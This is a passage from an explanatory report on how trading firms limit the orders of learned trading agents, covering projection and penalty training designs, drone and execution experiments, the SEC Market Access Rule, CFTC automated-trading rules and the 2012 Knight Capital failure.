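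### A different cost for each excess

The usual remedy charges the agent for the size of the correction. The penalty is

h = w‖a − Φ(s,a)‖²,

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. In units of 100 shares, an order for 150 exceeds the permitted purchase by 0.5 and costs 0.25w. An order for 400 exceeds it by 3 and costs 9w, and an order for 5,000 exceeds it by 49 and costs 2,401w. The three orders still buy the same 100 shares, but they no longer earn the same reward. At 400 shares the penalty gives the critic a slope of −6w, which pulls the order down toward 100. Once the proposal falls below 100, the value of the trade itself pulls it toward 60.

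The right weight depends on the unit. Measured in single shares, the same three penalties would be 2,500w, 90,000w and 24,010,000w, so a weight that worked well in hundreds of shares could overwhelm the rest of the reward.

In the first design, developers subtract h from the reward. Doing so does not repair the second design, because training still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the policy's training objective, where it bypasses the correction. This term depends only on the current order and can move it no further than the edge of the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues suggest a second critic that predicts the sum of present and future penalties for a proposed order. This critic can discourage an order that is permitted now but likely to lead to corrections later.

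*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work beside people, softens the projection during training. Applied to the purchase limit, its formula would minimize ½(b − a)² + (κ/2)(b − 1)² for orders above the limit, which gives b = (a + κ)/(1 + κ). With κ = 9, proposals of 1.5, 4 and 50 become 1.05, 1.3 and 5.9, so they remain distinct, and the slope of b with respect to a is 0.1 instead of zero. *SAGE* uses the softened values only to train the policy and still sends the robot the exactly corrected action.

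### Results on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a point around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which has a deterministic policy. They trained each version seven times, tested each run on ten random seeds, and tried every penalty with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

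The table gives TD3's average returns, which are all negative, so a figure closer to zero is better. For the versions with a remedy, the table shows the weight with the best average return.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, added distance | Policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
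| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the environment design was clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs of the policy design failed to settle on a good policy. Both remedies improved the policy design on every task, and in Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, at least one of them matched or beat the penalized environment design on each task. The results varied widely, with standard deviations between about 5 and 23. The comparison also favors the versions with a remedy, because their weight was the best of four, chosen after seeing the test results, while the plain versions had only one attempt.

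Penalties often reduced the number of corrections, but sometimes worsened the return too much. When the correction was built into the environment, a penalty weight of 2 cut the drone's average from 194 corrections to 46 and improved its return. For the building, a weight of 1 eliminated corrections, down from about 17, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the obstacle course, a weight of 2 raised the number of corrections from 84 to 97 and worsened the return to −48.1. The shortest path to the goal there always ran through an obstacle, so the task conflicted with the limit. A trading agent with a large order to fill under a tight cap faces a similar conflict, so its developers could not assume that a heavier penalty would produce fewer forbidden orders.

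For A2C, the two unmodified designs gave identical results, as the proof requires. On the pendulum they averaged a return of −177.1 with 170 corrections, and a penalty of weight 0.5 improved the return to −24.6 with fewer than one correction. On the obstacle course, every penalty made the return worse. A2C's figures for the building are less reliable because two penalized versions that should match do not, and the results for the added distance are identical to TD3's in every digit.

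The policy design took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train with TD3, depending on how hard the projection was to compute. The extra training time would mostly disappear for a simple cap on one quantity, where the corrected order is the smaller of two numbers and its slope is either 1 or 0, but would matter more for a limit on the combined risk of many positions. Markgraf and colleagues consider the unmodified environment design a strong starting point, especially when a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

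### Adding the correction before or after training

In both designs, the correction runs while the policy learns. A firm could instead train an agent without limits and add the correction when the agent goes live. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared training with the correction to adding it afterward, using a drone that had to fly a figure eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the figure exactly without breaking a limit.

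The correction, called a safety filter, uses a model of the drone to check 50 times a second whether a safe path exists over the next 20 steps. If necessary, it makes the smallest change to the drone's controls that keeps a safe path available. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly push against a limit and be pushed back, which makes the flight jerky. Control engineers call this chattering, and it is similar to a trading agent repeatedly sending an order that the gateway refuses.

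Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed training in three ways. They filtered the actions, subtracted a penalty of α times the squared correction from the reward, and started every flight from a state in which the filter could keep the drone safe. They trained five policies of each kind and tested them from 100 starting points, with a maximum return of 250. For comparison, they also trained policies without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation.

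| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in controls, with filter | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
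| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, no policies broke a limit in testing, whether or not they had trained with it. Training with the filter raised the return by 7%, from 200.2 to 214.1. The gain over the best policy trained without it was only 2%, which is small next to standard deviations of about 14. The filter's larger effect was during training, when it almost eliminated violations. This is essential for a drone that learns by flying, but matters less for a trading agent that learns in a simulator.

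The experiments did not count the filter's corrections. The fourth column measures how abruptly the controls changed, which is only indirect evidence of how often the filter corrected the policy. Training with the filter and α = 1 cut this abruptness by more than half compared with no filter and no penalty, though a simple penalty of 0.1 for violations reduced it more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a simulated drifting car. In three episodes from different stages of training, the filter corrected the steering heavily at first and less later, but three episodes are too few to establish a rate.

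On a real drone, with five flights per version, policies trained with the filter and α = 1 averaged a return of 316.1 out of a maximum of 375. Policies trained without the filter averaged 263.5 with no penalty for violations and 311.7 with a penalty of 1. Again, most of the advantage disappeared once the comparison policy had a suitable penalty.

An agent trained with a correction can come to depend on it, as the column of returns without the filter shows. With α = 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2. These policies had learned to fly with the filter's help, much as the masked game-players had learned to rely on their mask. With α = 10, the average return held up without the filter, but the policies still broke limits. As *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains, the guarantee covers the corrected action, not the policy that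 proposed it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because its robot policies learn to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

### A selling agent under a volume cap

*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) applies the environment design to trading. The agent has to sell 100,000 shares of one stock in a day on two simulated exchanges. Each minute it chooses how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it will accept.

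The agent has three limits. It may not account for more than 10% of the volume on either exchange in any minute, offer shares at more than a small percentage below the best bid (0.5% in the example), or trade with itself. A shield cuts an excessive quantity to the cap and raises a price that is too low. The reward includes a penalty proportional to how far the proposed order broke a limit, even though the shield prevents the violation.

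The simulator, built on the open-source platform ABIDES, contains market makers, about a thousand random traders, and smaller groups that follow trends or trade on their estimate of the stock's value. Borjigin and He trained the agent for 4,000 simulated days with PPO, an algorithm whose policy draws its actions at random, and tested it on 100 more. They measured implementation shortfall, the gap between the price at the start and the average price received, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

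| Strategy | Average cost (basis points) | Highest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with shield | 2.15 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Agent without shield | 2.05 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Sales in proportion to expected volume | 2.45 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal sales each minute | 2.80 | 10.0% | 0 |

The shielded agent cost 0.1 basis points more than the unshielded agent, a difference that was not statistically significant, and its results varied less from day to day. Tightening the cap to 5% of volume raised the cost to about 3.5 basis points, while loosening it from 10% to 50% lowered the cost only to about 1.85. On a $5 million order, 0.3 basis points is $150.

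In another test, Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through some days. In the run they describe, trading volume then jumped and the agent sold about 20% of one minute's volume, twice its cap. Training with a penalty had not taught the policy to stay within the limit without the shield. This agrees with the drone results, although we can't tell from one run how often it would happen.

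The study is a useful example of the design, but its numbers are weak evidence. There were no violations because the shield's code cuts every order to the cap, not because the agent learned to stay under it. The agent only sells, so the rule against trading with itself was never tested. Another strategy, which sold everything at once, is listed with nearly 100% of the volume and no violations, which cannot both be right under a 10% cap. Borjigin and He also write that the agent still beat the other strategies when they raised its message delay to 500 milliseconds, but their figures show its cost rising to 2.55 while the volume-based strategy's stayed near 2.4. The audits in the title would use zero-knowledge proofs, which would show cryptographically that the agent kept to its limits without disclosing its trades. The prototype produced no such proofs and sent its logs to a mock verifier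 instead.

The shield can let the agent exceed the volume limit, because a minute's volume isn't known until the minute ends and the shield has to estimate it from recent trading. With a 10% limit, if 10,000 shares traded in the last minute, the shield allows the agent to trade 1,000 in this one. If total volume then falls to 4,000, the agent's 1,000 shares are 25% of it. Even with a perfect estimate, the agent might not finish its order. Selling 100,000 shares at no more than 10% of volume requires at least a million shares to trade that day, and Borjigin and He did not test a day with too little volume.

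### Correction and refusal

The drones, pendulums and buildings in these experiments obey fairly well-known physical laws, and none of the control tasks involves trading orders. The reasoning about aliasing carries over best, because it depends only on several proposals having the same result. The gains from each remedy may well be larger or smaller in a market.

The larger difference is that these filters correct an action, while a gateway usually refuses it. If the policy holds 900 shares under a cap of 1,000 and tries to buy 400 more, a filter reduces the order to 100, but a gateway rejects the whole order. The simulated gateways of Nandi and colleagues add the full quantity of a new order to the orders already waiting and reject the entire new order if the total exceeds the cap.

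Refusal makes aliasing worse, because every excessive order has the same result as sending no order. It also creates a sudden drop at the limit. If the limit is 100 shares, an order for 100 buys 100 shares, but an order for 101 buys none. A squared-distance penalty can still separate the refused orders in training, but the simulator must know the limit to calculate the distance, and a rejection that identifies only the broken rule doesn't include the limit.

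An agent trained with a correction may therefore do badly in live trading if its orders go straight to a gateway without being corrected. It may have learned to propose 400 shares because doing so reliably bought 100. The gateway would reject the order for 400, and a deterministic policy may keep proposing it. Developers can avoid this by training the agent in a simulator that rejects orders as the gateway does, or by also applying the correction in live trading, before orders reach the gateway.

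If the correction stays in place, it prevents most refusals. After the first purchase of 100, the position is at its cap, and the correction reduces any further proposal to buy to zero, so no order leaves the firm. This works only while the correction is at least as strict as the gateway. Suppose the broker lowers its cap to 950 and the firm's filter still uses 1,000. The filter then turns every large proposal into an order for 100, the gateway refuses each one, and the agent never buys the 50 shares it is allowed.

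Correction can also hide a fault that refusal would expose. An order for 5,000 shares from an agent that can buy only 100 may come from a faulty data feed, but a projection reduces it to an ordinary-looking purchase and sends it to the market. A refusal stops the trade and leaves a record at the gateway. A firm could keep some of this protection by logging every correction and correcting only small excesses. An order for 150 shares would then become 100, while an order for 5,000 would stop the agent until a person had looked at it.

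## The US Market Access Rule

A trading firm can choose whether to correct its agent's orders, but US law requires a broker-dealer to check them before they reach a stock exchange. A broker-dealer is a firm registered to trade securities for customers, for itself or for both. Under Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, the broker-dealer whose exchange access the order uses must do the checking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply by July 2011.

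### Orders that skipped the broker

US stock exchanges admit only broker-dealers as members. Other traders send their orders under a member's identifier, and the member is legally responsible for all trading under it. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems to the exchange, while sponsored access bypasses those systems. Before the rule, some brokers that sponsored customers applied no pre-trade checks, an arrangement known as unfiltered or naked access. Others accepted the customer's assurance that its own checks were suitable.

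In the release that adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) cited an estimate that unfiltered access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US stocks. One broker that commented on the proposal put the range at 10% to 38%. The SEC also gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

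Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, erroneous orders from a single participant drove Google's shares down by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced that it had lost $6.3 million in a quarter because a firm trading through it had far exceeded its credit limits.

Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's aim, but many disagreed about who should do the checking. Some wanted exchanges to do more of it, since an exchange can treat every order alike and knows its own rules best. The SEC replied that brokers could use an exchange's tools, but the duty belonged to the firm responsible for the orders. Others objected that the checks would slow orders down, make some fast strategies unworkable and take business from small brokers. The SEC accepted that small brokers might suffer but considered the harm justified. It added that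 the ban on unfiltered access covers every broker, so a large firm cannot win customers by offering to skip the checks.

Estimates of the rule's cost differed widely. The SEC expected brokers to need an average of 150 hours of initial work, because it assumed 95% of firms would only have to upgrade existing systems. Two commenters said buying suitable systems would cost more than $1 million or $2 million a year.

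### What the broker must check

The rule covers securities orders sent to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a venue that matches orders without being registered as an exchange. It applies to the broker's own trading and its customers' orders. The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, so each broker sets its own exact numerical limits.

To limit financial losses, the broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and must reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC expects the broker to count orders toward these thresholds when they enter the market, rather than when they trade, because exposure can build up very quickly. The broker may give less weight to orders that are unlikely to trade if it has a reasonable model of how often they do.

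Such a discount can understate a customer's exposure when the customer retrains its agent. Suppose that 5% of a customer's orders have traded in the past and its threshold is $1 million (both numbers are invented). The broker might then allow $20 million of waiting orders. If the new policy prices its orders so that all of them trade, the customer's exposure will be 20 times the threshold. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking their models for accuracy, but a check on past orders would reveal the change only after some of the damage had occurred.

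A broker can also divide a threshold among venues. In the SEC's example, a customer with $1 million of credit and access to five venues gets $200,000 at each. The broker may not use unused credit at one venue to justify raising the limit at another. This method is simple and safe, but the broker may have to refuse an order from a customer that has used only a fifth of its total credit.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems have to count against the threshold. The broker should consider the customer's other trading when it sets the threshold, but does not have to count each futures order against it. An agent that trades both stocks and futures could therefore stay within its threshold while its total exposure kept growing.

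The broker must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. The check can apply to each order or to several orders over a short period. Checking several orders together can stop a series of orders that would each pass a single-order limit. If a broker allows no more than 100,000 shares a minute and an agent sends fifteen orders of 20,000 shares within a minute, the broker accepts only the first five.

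Duplicate orders are harder to define, because a fast trader may have good reasons to send the same order many times. The SEC lets brokers consider a customer's trading habits, and says checks may be looser for a high-frequency trader than for a retail investor. The loosest checks may therefore apply to the customers whose trading agents could repeat an order fastest if they malfunctioned.

The broker must apply all of these checks before the order reaches the venue. SEC staff ruled out a method called "chase and cancel", in which the broker lets a forbidden order through and immediately sends a cancellation, because the order might trade before it is cancelled. They also ruled out scrambling an order so that the exchange cannot process it. The rule and the staff's answers refer to rejecting orders and don't address whether a broker could instead reduce an order to the permitted size, as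 a projection would.

The rule also does not limit how many times a customer may submit orders that the broker refuses. An agent stuck at its cap could send 36,000 such orders an hour, as in the earlier example, and the broker would meet the rule's requirement by keeping them all out of the market.

Besides the financial checks, the broker needs controls for compliance with other market rules. Some of these must also run before an order is entered, including checks for trading halts, for securities that the customer may not trade, and for the duty to locate shares before selling them short (selling borrowed shares). Only people and accounts that the broker has authorized may use its trading systems. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade, but they can search for manipulation or fraud later.

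At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective and document the review. Its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certification does not guarantee that the controls will stop every bad order. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 led to an SEC case under the rule.

### Who may hold the controls

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the required controls. According to the SEC, this means that the broker can monitor them directly in real time and that only the broker can adjust them. If a customer needs a higher credit limit during the trading day, only the broker's staff may decide to raise it. The SEC reasons that a customer who controlled the checks on its own orders would in effect be policing itself.

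In one narrow exception, a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, if that firm has better access to the person behind the order and to that person's trading information. For example, the firm that deals directly with an investor may know which securities the investor is barred from trading. The broker must first investigate the other firm and sign a written contract that names the checks, and it remains responsible for them afterward. SEC staff say the exception does not apply if the other broker-dealer is trading for its own account. The broker may not hand over financial checks, such as credit thresholds and order-size limits, even to a sister company.

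A broker can have control of a system that it buys from an outside supplier or that an exchange provides, even if the system runs on the supplier's premises. The broker must investigate whether the system works and may not just rely on the supplier's assurances, even when the supplier is an exchange. The supplier may change a setting on the broker's behalf only when the broker specifically instructs it to make that change.

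The supplier also has to be independent of the customer whose orders the system checks. The SEC looks at the substance of their relationship, so a supplier that shares no owners with the customer can still fail to qualify if it has a large business interest in pleasing that customer. SEC staff suggest that brokers examine public information about both companies and ask each to certify its independence.

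The staff allow the broker's controls to run on a customer's premises if the broker closely monitors their security and keeps exclusive control of them. The legal test therefore depends mainly on who can change the controls and little on where they run.

The rule requires only one set of these pre-trade controls for any order. The SEC clarified this after several commenters feared that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the checks. Customers may add stricter limits of their own but are not required to, so the defense in depth that FIA recommends is largely voluntary under the rule.

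### Could a limit inside the policy comply?

The rule's text does not mention learned agents. In 2014, SEC staff wrote about orders generated by "a pre-programmed set of instructions", which does not describe a neural network very well. But they also said that the controls apply to all orders, so a learned policy's orders are surely covered. It is less clear whether a limit inside the policy could count as one of the required controls. The rule is binding, the adopting release records how the SEC understood it, and the 2014 answers express only the staff's views. None of the three discusses a mask or a penalty, so applying them to either involves some inference.

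A broker-dealer trading with its own model is the most favorable case, because there is no customer and the broker controls both the model and the limit. The rule still requires the broker to set a capital threshold in advance and reject orders that would exceed it.

A training penalty would almost certainly fail to meet the rule. It would not block a large order if the policy sent one anyway, and the broker's staff could not adjust the limit during the day without retraining the network.

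A mask comes much closer to meeting the rule, since staff can adjust it and it keeps the forbidden order out of the market, which is the rule's purpose. The policy never produces the forbidden order, so one could object that the mask doesn't reject anything. That objection seems weak because the rule requires only reasonable design, but no SEC text settles the question.

Two other problems are more serious. First, the threshold has to cover the whole firm's trading, but a mask usually checks only one agent's position. If the firm's threshold is $50 million and ten agents each have a mask that allows $10 million, the firm can reach $100 million without any agent exceeding its own limit. Second, the SEC expects the controls to detect malfunctioning algorithms and block their orders, but a mask may fail along with the algorithm it is supposed to restrain if it shares the policy's data feed or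 if a developer can leave it out by omitting one argument.

A broker could solve both problems by moving the check into a separate program that counts orders from all of its agents and that only its risk staff can change. This program would effectively be a risk gateway. Each policy could still use a mask to avoid sending orders that the gateway would refuse, but the broker would not need to rely on the mask for compliance.

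When a hedge fund sends orders through a broker, the fund is the broker's customer, and the SEC does not allow the broker to rely on risk technology that the fund designed, built or maintained. One money managers' association argued in its comment letter that customers' technology could be just as effective. Another commenter suggested that a broker might buy a customer's system and disable the customer's access to it. The SEC acknowledged that some customers had sophisticated systems but still required brokers to use technology developed independently of their customers.

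The fund's mask therefore cannot replace the broker's check, even if the fund gives the broker the only password or proves that the mask never fails. The exception for allocating regulatory checks doesn't change this, because it covers only registered broker-dealers and excludes financial checks. The same reasoning would apply to a retail investor's AI agent, and probably to a model that a broker-dealer moved into a sister company that then traded through the broker-dealer as a customer.

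The fund may keep its mask as an additional limit to prevent refusals, but it has to update the mask whenever the broker changes the threshold.

**A model supplied by a vendor.** How the rule applies depends on who uses the model. If a broker-dealer buys it to trade for itself, the vendor may also supply the risk controls, as long as the broker investigates them and is the only one able to adjust them. A limit that exists only in the network's parameters would not qualify, but a mask with a setting that only the broker can change might, subject to the same doubts as a mask the broker built itself.

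The SEC lets an independent vendor install upgrades if the broker investigates any changes to the controls. If the vendor sent a new version of the model each week with the mask in the same file, the broker would have to confirm each time that the mask still worked and that its limits had not changed. It would be easier to keep the limits in a separate file that the vendor's updates cannot change.

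If instead a hedge fund buys the model and trades through a broker, the vendor works for the broker's customer. The broker might also want to buy its risk checks from that vendor, which could plausibly say that it does not belong to the fund. But the vendor may not want to supply checks that restrict the trading of a fund paying it large fees. Whether that relationship would disqualify the vendor would depend on the facts, and the SEC's texts do not say what level of fees would be too high.

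### What examiners found

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US broker-dealers and examines whether they follow the rule. The 2026 findings in FINRA's *Market Access Rule* list recurring faults but do not include the number of firms that had each one.

Some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business. If a firm that normally trades $5 million a day sets its limit at $500 million, a fault could multiply its trading a hundredfold before the limit stopped it (again, the figures are invented). Other firms could not show why they had chosen their limits. Some had no adequate procedure for approving increases during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases ended.

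Other firms left certain types of order out of their price checks. FINRA names limit-on-close orders, which trade only at the closing price and only within a stated limit, and market-maker peg orders, whose prices follow the market automatically. A learned agent could make such a gap worse. If its simulator copied the gateway, including the gap, training might reward the agent for using an unchecked order type whenever the gateway would have refused a checked one, even if the agent did not understand the rule.

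Firms also relied on several stand-alone systems without looking at them together. FINRA gives the example of a broker that fails to notice excessive messages from one customer across connections and venues. Suppose a broker allows 500 messages a second on each of five connections, and an agent sends 400 on each. No system raises an alarm, although the agent is sending 2,000 messages a second in total. A broker that looked at the total might notice an agent repeating refused orders, which the separate systems could miss.

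In the last of these cases, firms let an exchange or alternative trading system set their financial thresholds without taking part in the decision. That violates the requirement for direct and exclusive control, and a limit chosen to protect the exchange's market may be far too high for a small broker. Some firms that used outside tools did not understand how the tools worked.

FINRA also considers it effective practice for firms to test whether a hard block, which the trader cannot override, triggers at its limit. For a soft block, which staff can release, it considers it effective to have written steps for deciding when to release an order and to have a supervisor review the reasons.

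When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller child orders, FINRA also suggests comparing each one with the price at the time of the first. If each child order could instead be priced up to 1% below the latest trade, ten in a row could push the price down by almost 10% without any of them failing the check. A fixed reference would also be useful for a learned agent, because a policy that reacts to the latest price can otherwise follow its own trades downward.

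### A change proposed in 2026

In June 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which the Market Access Rule refers to. Rule 611 generally prevents a venue from trading a stock at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. To comply, exchanges pay brokers to route orders to other exchanges. The Market Access Rule exempts that routing from most of its checks because the orders have just passed through another broker's controls. Routing brokers still have to check for erroneous and duplicate orders.

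Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* reports that the SEC wants to abolish Rule 611 entirely and make what its announcement calls "conforming changes to other related provisions" (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)*, 2026). If Rule 611 goes, the exemption for routing will refer to a rule that no longer exists, so the SEC will presumably have to rewrite or remove the exemption. That would affect brokers that route for exchanges, but it would not change the main duties toward customers or the requirement of direct and exclusive control. No proposal to change those seems to have appeared in 2026. More changes to the surrounding rules may follow, since *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that proposals could come in early 2027.

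### Futures and the role of the exchange

The Market Access Rule does not cover ordinary futures contracts, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. In December 2015, the CFTC proposed its own rules for automated trading, known as Regulation AT. They would have required pre-trade controls at certain trading firms, at the brokers that handle futures orders, and at the exchanges. After objections, the CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 to require two sets of controls, one at either the trading firm or its broker and another at the exchange.

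Both versions would have required more than one layer of controls, which the Market Access Rule does not. The first would also have made some firms that run trading algorithms legally responsible for controls on their own trading, even if they served no customers. A mask might have helped such a firm meet that duty.

Commenters strongly opposed the proposals, complaining that the controls would overlap, the requirements were too detailed and the costs exceeded the benefits. Their main objection was to provisions that would have made more trading firms register with the CFTC and hand over their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC voted three to two to abandon the plan (CFTC, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while technology kept changing.

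The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) replaced it with three short principles. Exchanges must have rules for their participants that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, whether a person or a program sends them. They must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for these purposes.

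The principles protect the market's operation more than any one trader's money. The CFTC describes a disruption as an event that starts with one participant and significantly interferes with the exchange or with others' ability to trade. An agent that slowly built up a ruinous position might cause no disruption until it had to cover its losses.

Repeated refused orders could themselves disrupt an exchange. Tarbert mentioned that one participant's excessive messages could slow or close the gateways into an exchange's matching engine. Some exchanges penalize participants whose messages greatly outnumber their completed trades. An agent stuck at its cap would complete no trades, so it might quickly incur such a penalty if the exchange counted refused orders as messages.

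Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal, doubted that the principles would make exchanges do anything new. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, a contract on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat violators. Behnam thought the CFTC could have prevented the episode by requiring pre-trade controls, including message limits. The other dissenter, Dan Berkovitz, conceded that parts of Regulation AT may have gone too far but thought its work on identifying risks was worth keeping.

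When the CFTC adopted the final version, it answered critics who said that exchanges' interests differ from the public's and that such broad principles would be unenforceable. It replied that exchanges have a commercial interest in orderly markets, and cited a 2019 case in which it had punished a clearinghouse for breaking similarly broad principles. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* describes the requirement that exchanges make rules for their participants as potentially the most helpful of the three, because errors in one participant's systems can disrupt an entire market. The requirement gives an exchange a reason to ask how a firm tests and supervises its agent before the first order arrives, although each exchange decides how much to ask.

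## Knight Capital in 2012 and Goldman Sachs in 2013

Eight months after the Market Access Rule took full effect, a software fault cost the broker-dealer Knight Capital more than $460 million. A year later, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 options orders by mistake. Both firms had limits that could have contained the damage. Knight had not connected its limit to the system that sent the orders, and Goldman's limit stopped orders only until an employee lifted it.

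Both firms settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

### How Knight's router lost count

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. Its router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm (parent orders) and filled them by sending smaller child orders to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to changes Knight made to SMARS over nine years.

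The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a program for retail investors' orders on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers, where an order could still activate it. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order marked "yes" would start the new code on an updated server but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

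Power Peg originally had its own limit. A function counted the shares traded by its child orders, and Power Peg stopped sending more once the count reached the size of the parent order.

In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which no longer received the count and so behaved as if F had stayed at zero. With a parent order for 500 shares and child orders of 100, the original code would have stopped after five trades, but the altered code would never have stopped. Cheridito and Weiss's selling agent depends on its inventory record in the same way.

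The mistake did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg. Starting on July 27, 2012, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

On August 1, seven of the eight servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

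In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. These produced more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is nearly 1.9 million shares per customer order but only about 100 shares per execution, so a cap on order size would probably have stopped very few of the child orders.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

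### A limit that could not stop an order

Knight recorded the surplus shares in an account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Once a parent order was full, any further trades for it went into this account.

The 33 Account had a gross position limit of $2 million, so long and short positions both counted toward it instead of offsetting each other. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, for a gross position of $6.65 billion. If the position grew steadily and all of it went into the 33 Account, it passed the limit within the first second.

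The limit did not stop any orders because no automatic control checked the account against it before Knight sent an order. PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, showed positions only after trades. It raised no alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff watching it had to know them already. When trading was heavy, its reports were late and inaccurate.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from because the account combined positions from several sources. Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders, although the Market Access Rule required one.

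Knight lost about 7% of its gross position. At that rate, a $2 million position limit connected to order entry might have kept the loss to roughly $140,000. To hold the position to $2 million, the check would also have had to count orders that had not yet traded. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups left those orders out, so connecting those limits to order entry would not have been enough.

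A connected limit would have protected Knight's money but would not have fixed Power Peg. The old code already ignored completed trades and may well have ignored refused orders too. In that case, it would have kept sending orders to the gateway, like a frozen policy stuck at its cap, until someone switched it off.

Most of Knight's checks for errors in individual orders came before the router, in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling customer orders internally. These checks could not catch a fault that multiplied legitimate orders afterward. The SEC criticized Knight for having no adequate check at the last point before the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a parent order of 500 shares, such a check could have refused any child order that would bring the total above 500.

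One price control did apply to the child orders. It required their limit prices to be no more than 9.5% above the best offer for purchases, or 9.5% below the best bid for sales, measured when the router received the parent order. However, it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed the surplus trades as long as prices moved by less than 9.5%.

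Knight's staff had missed these gaps in their reviews. Before the rule took effect, they listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Reviewers who check only existing controls can overlook an essential one that is missing.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not look broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In March 2012, its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not noticing that this wording was a drafting error. The SEC treated it as a violation because he should have certified that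 the controls themselves complied.

### Unread warnings and a failed repair

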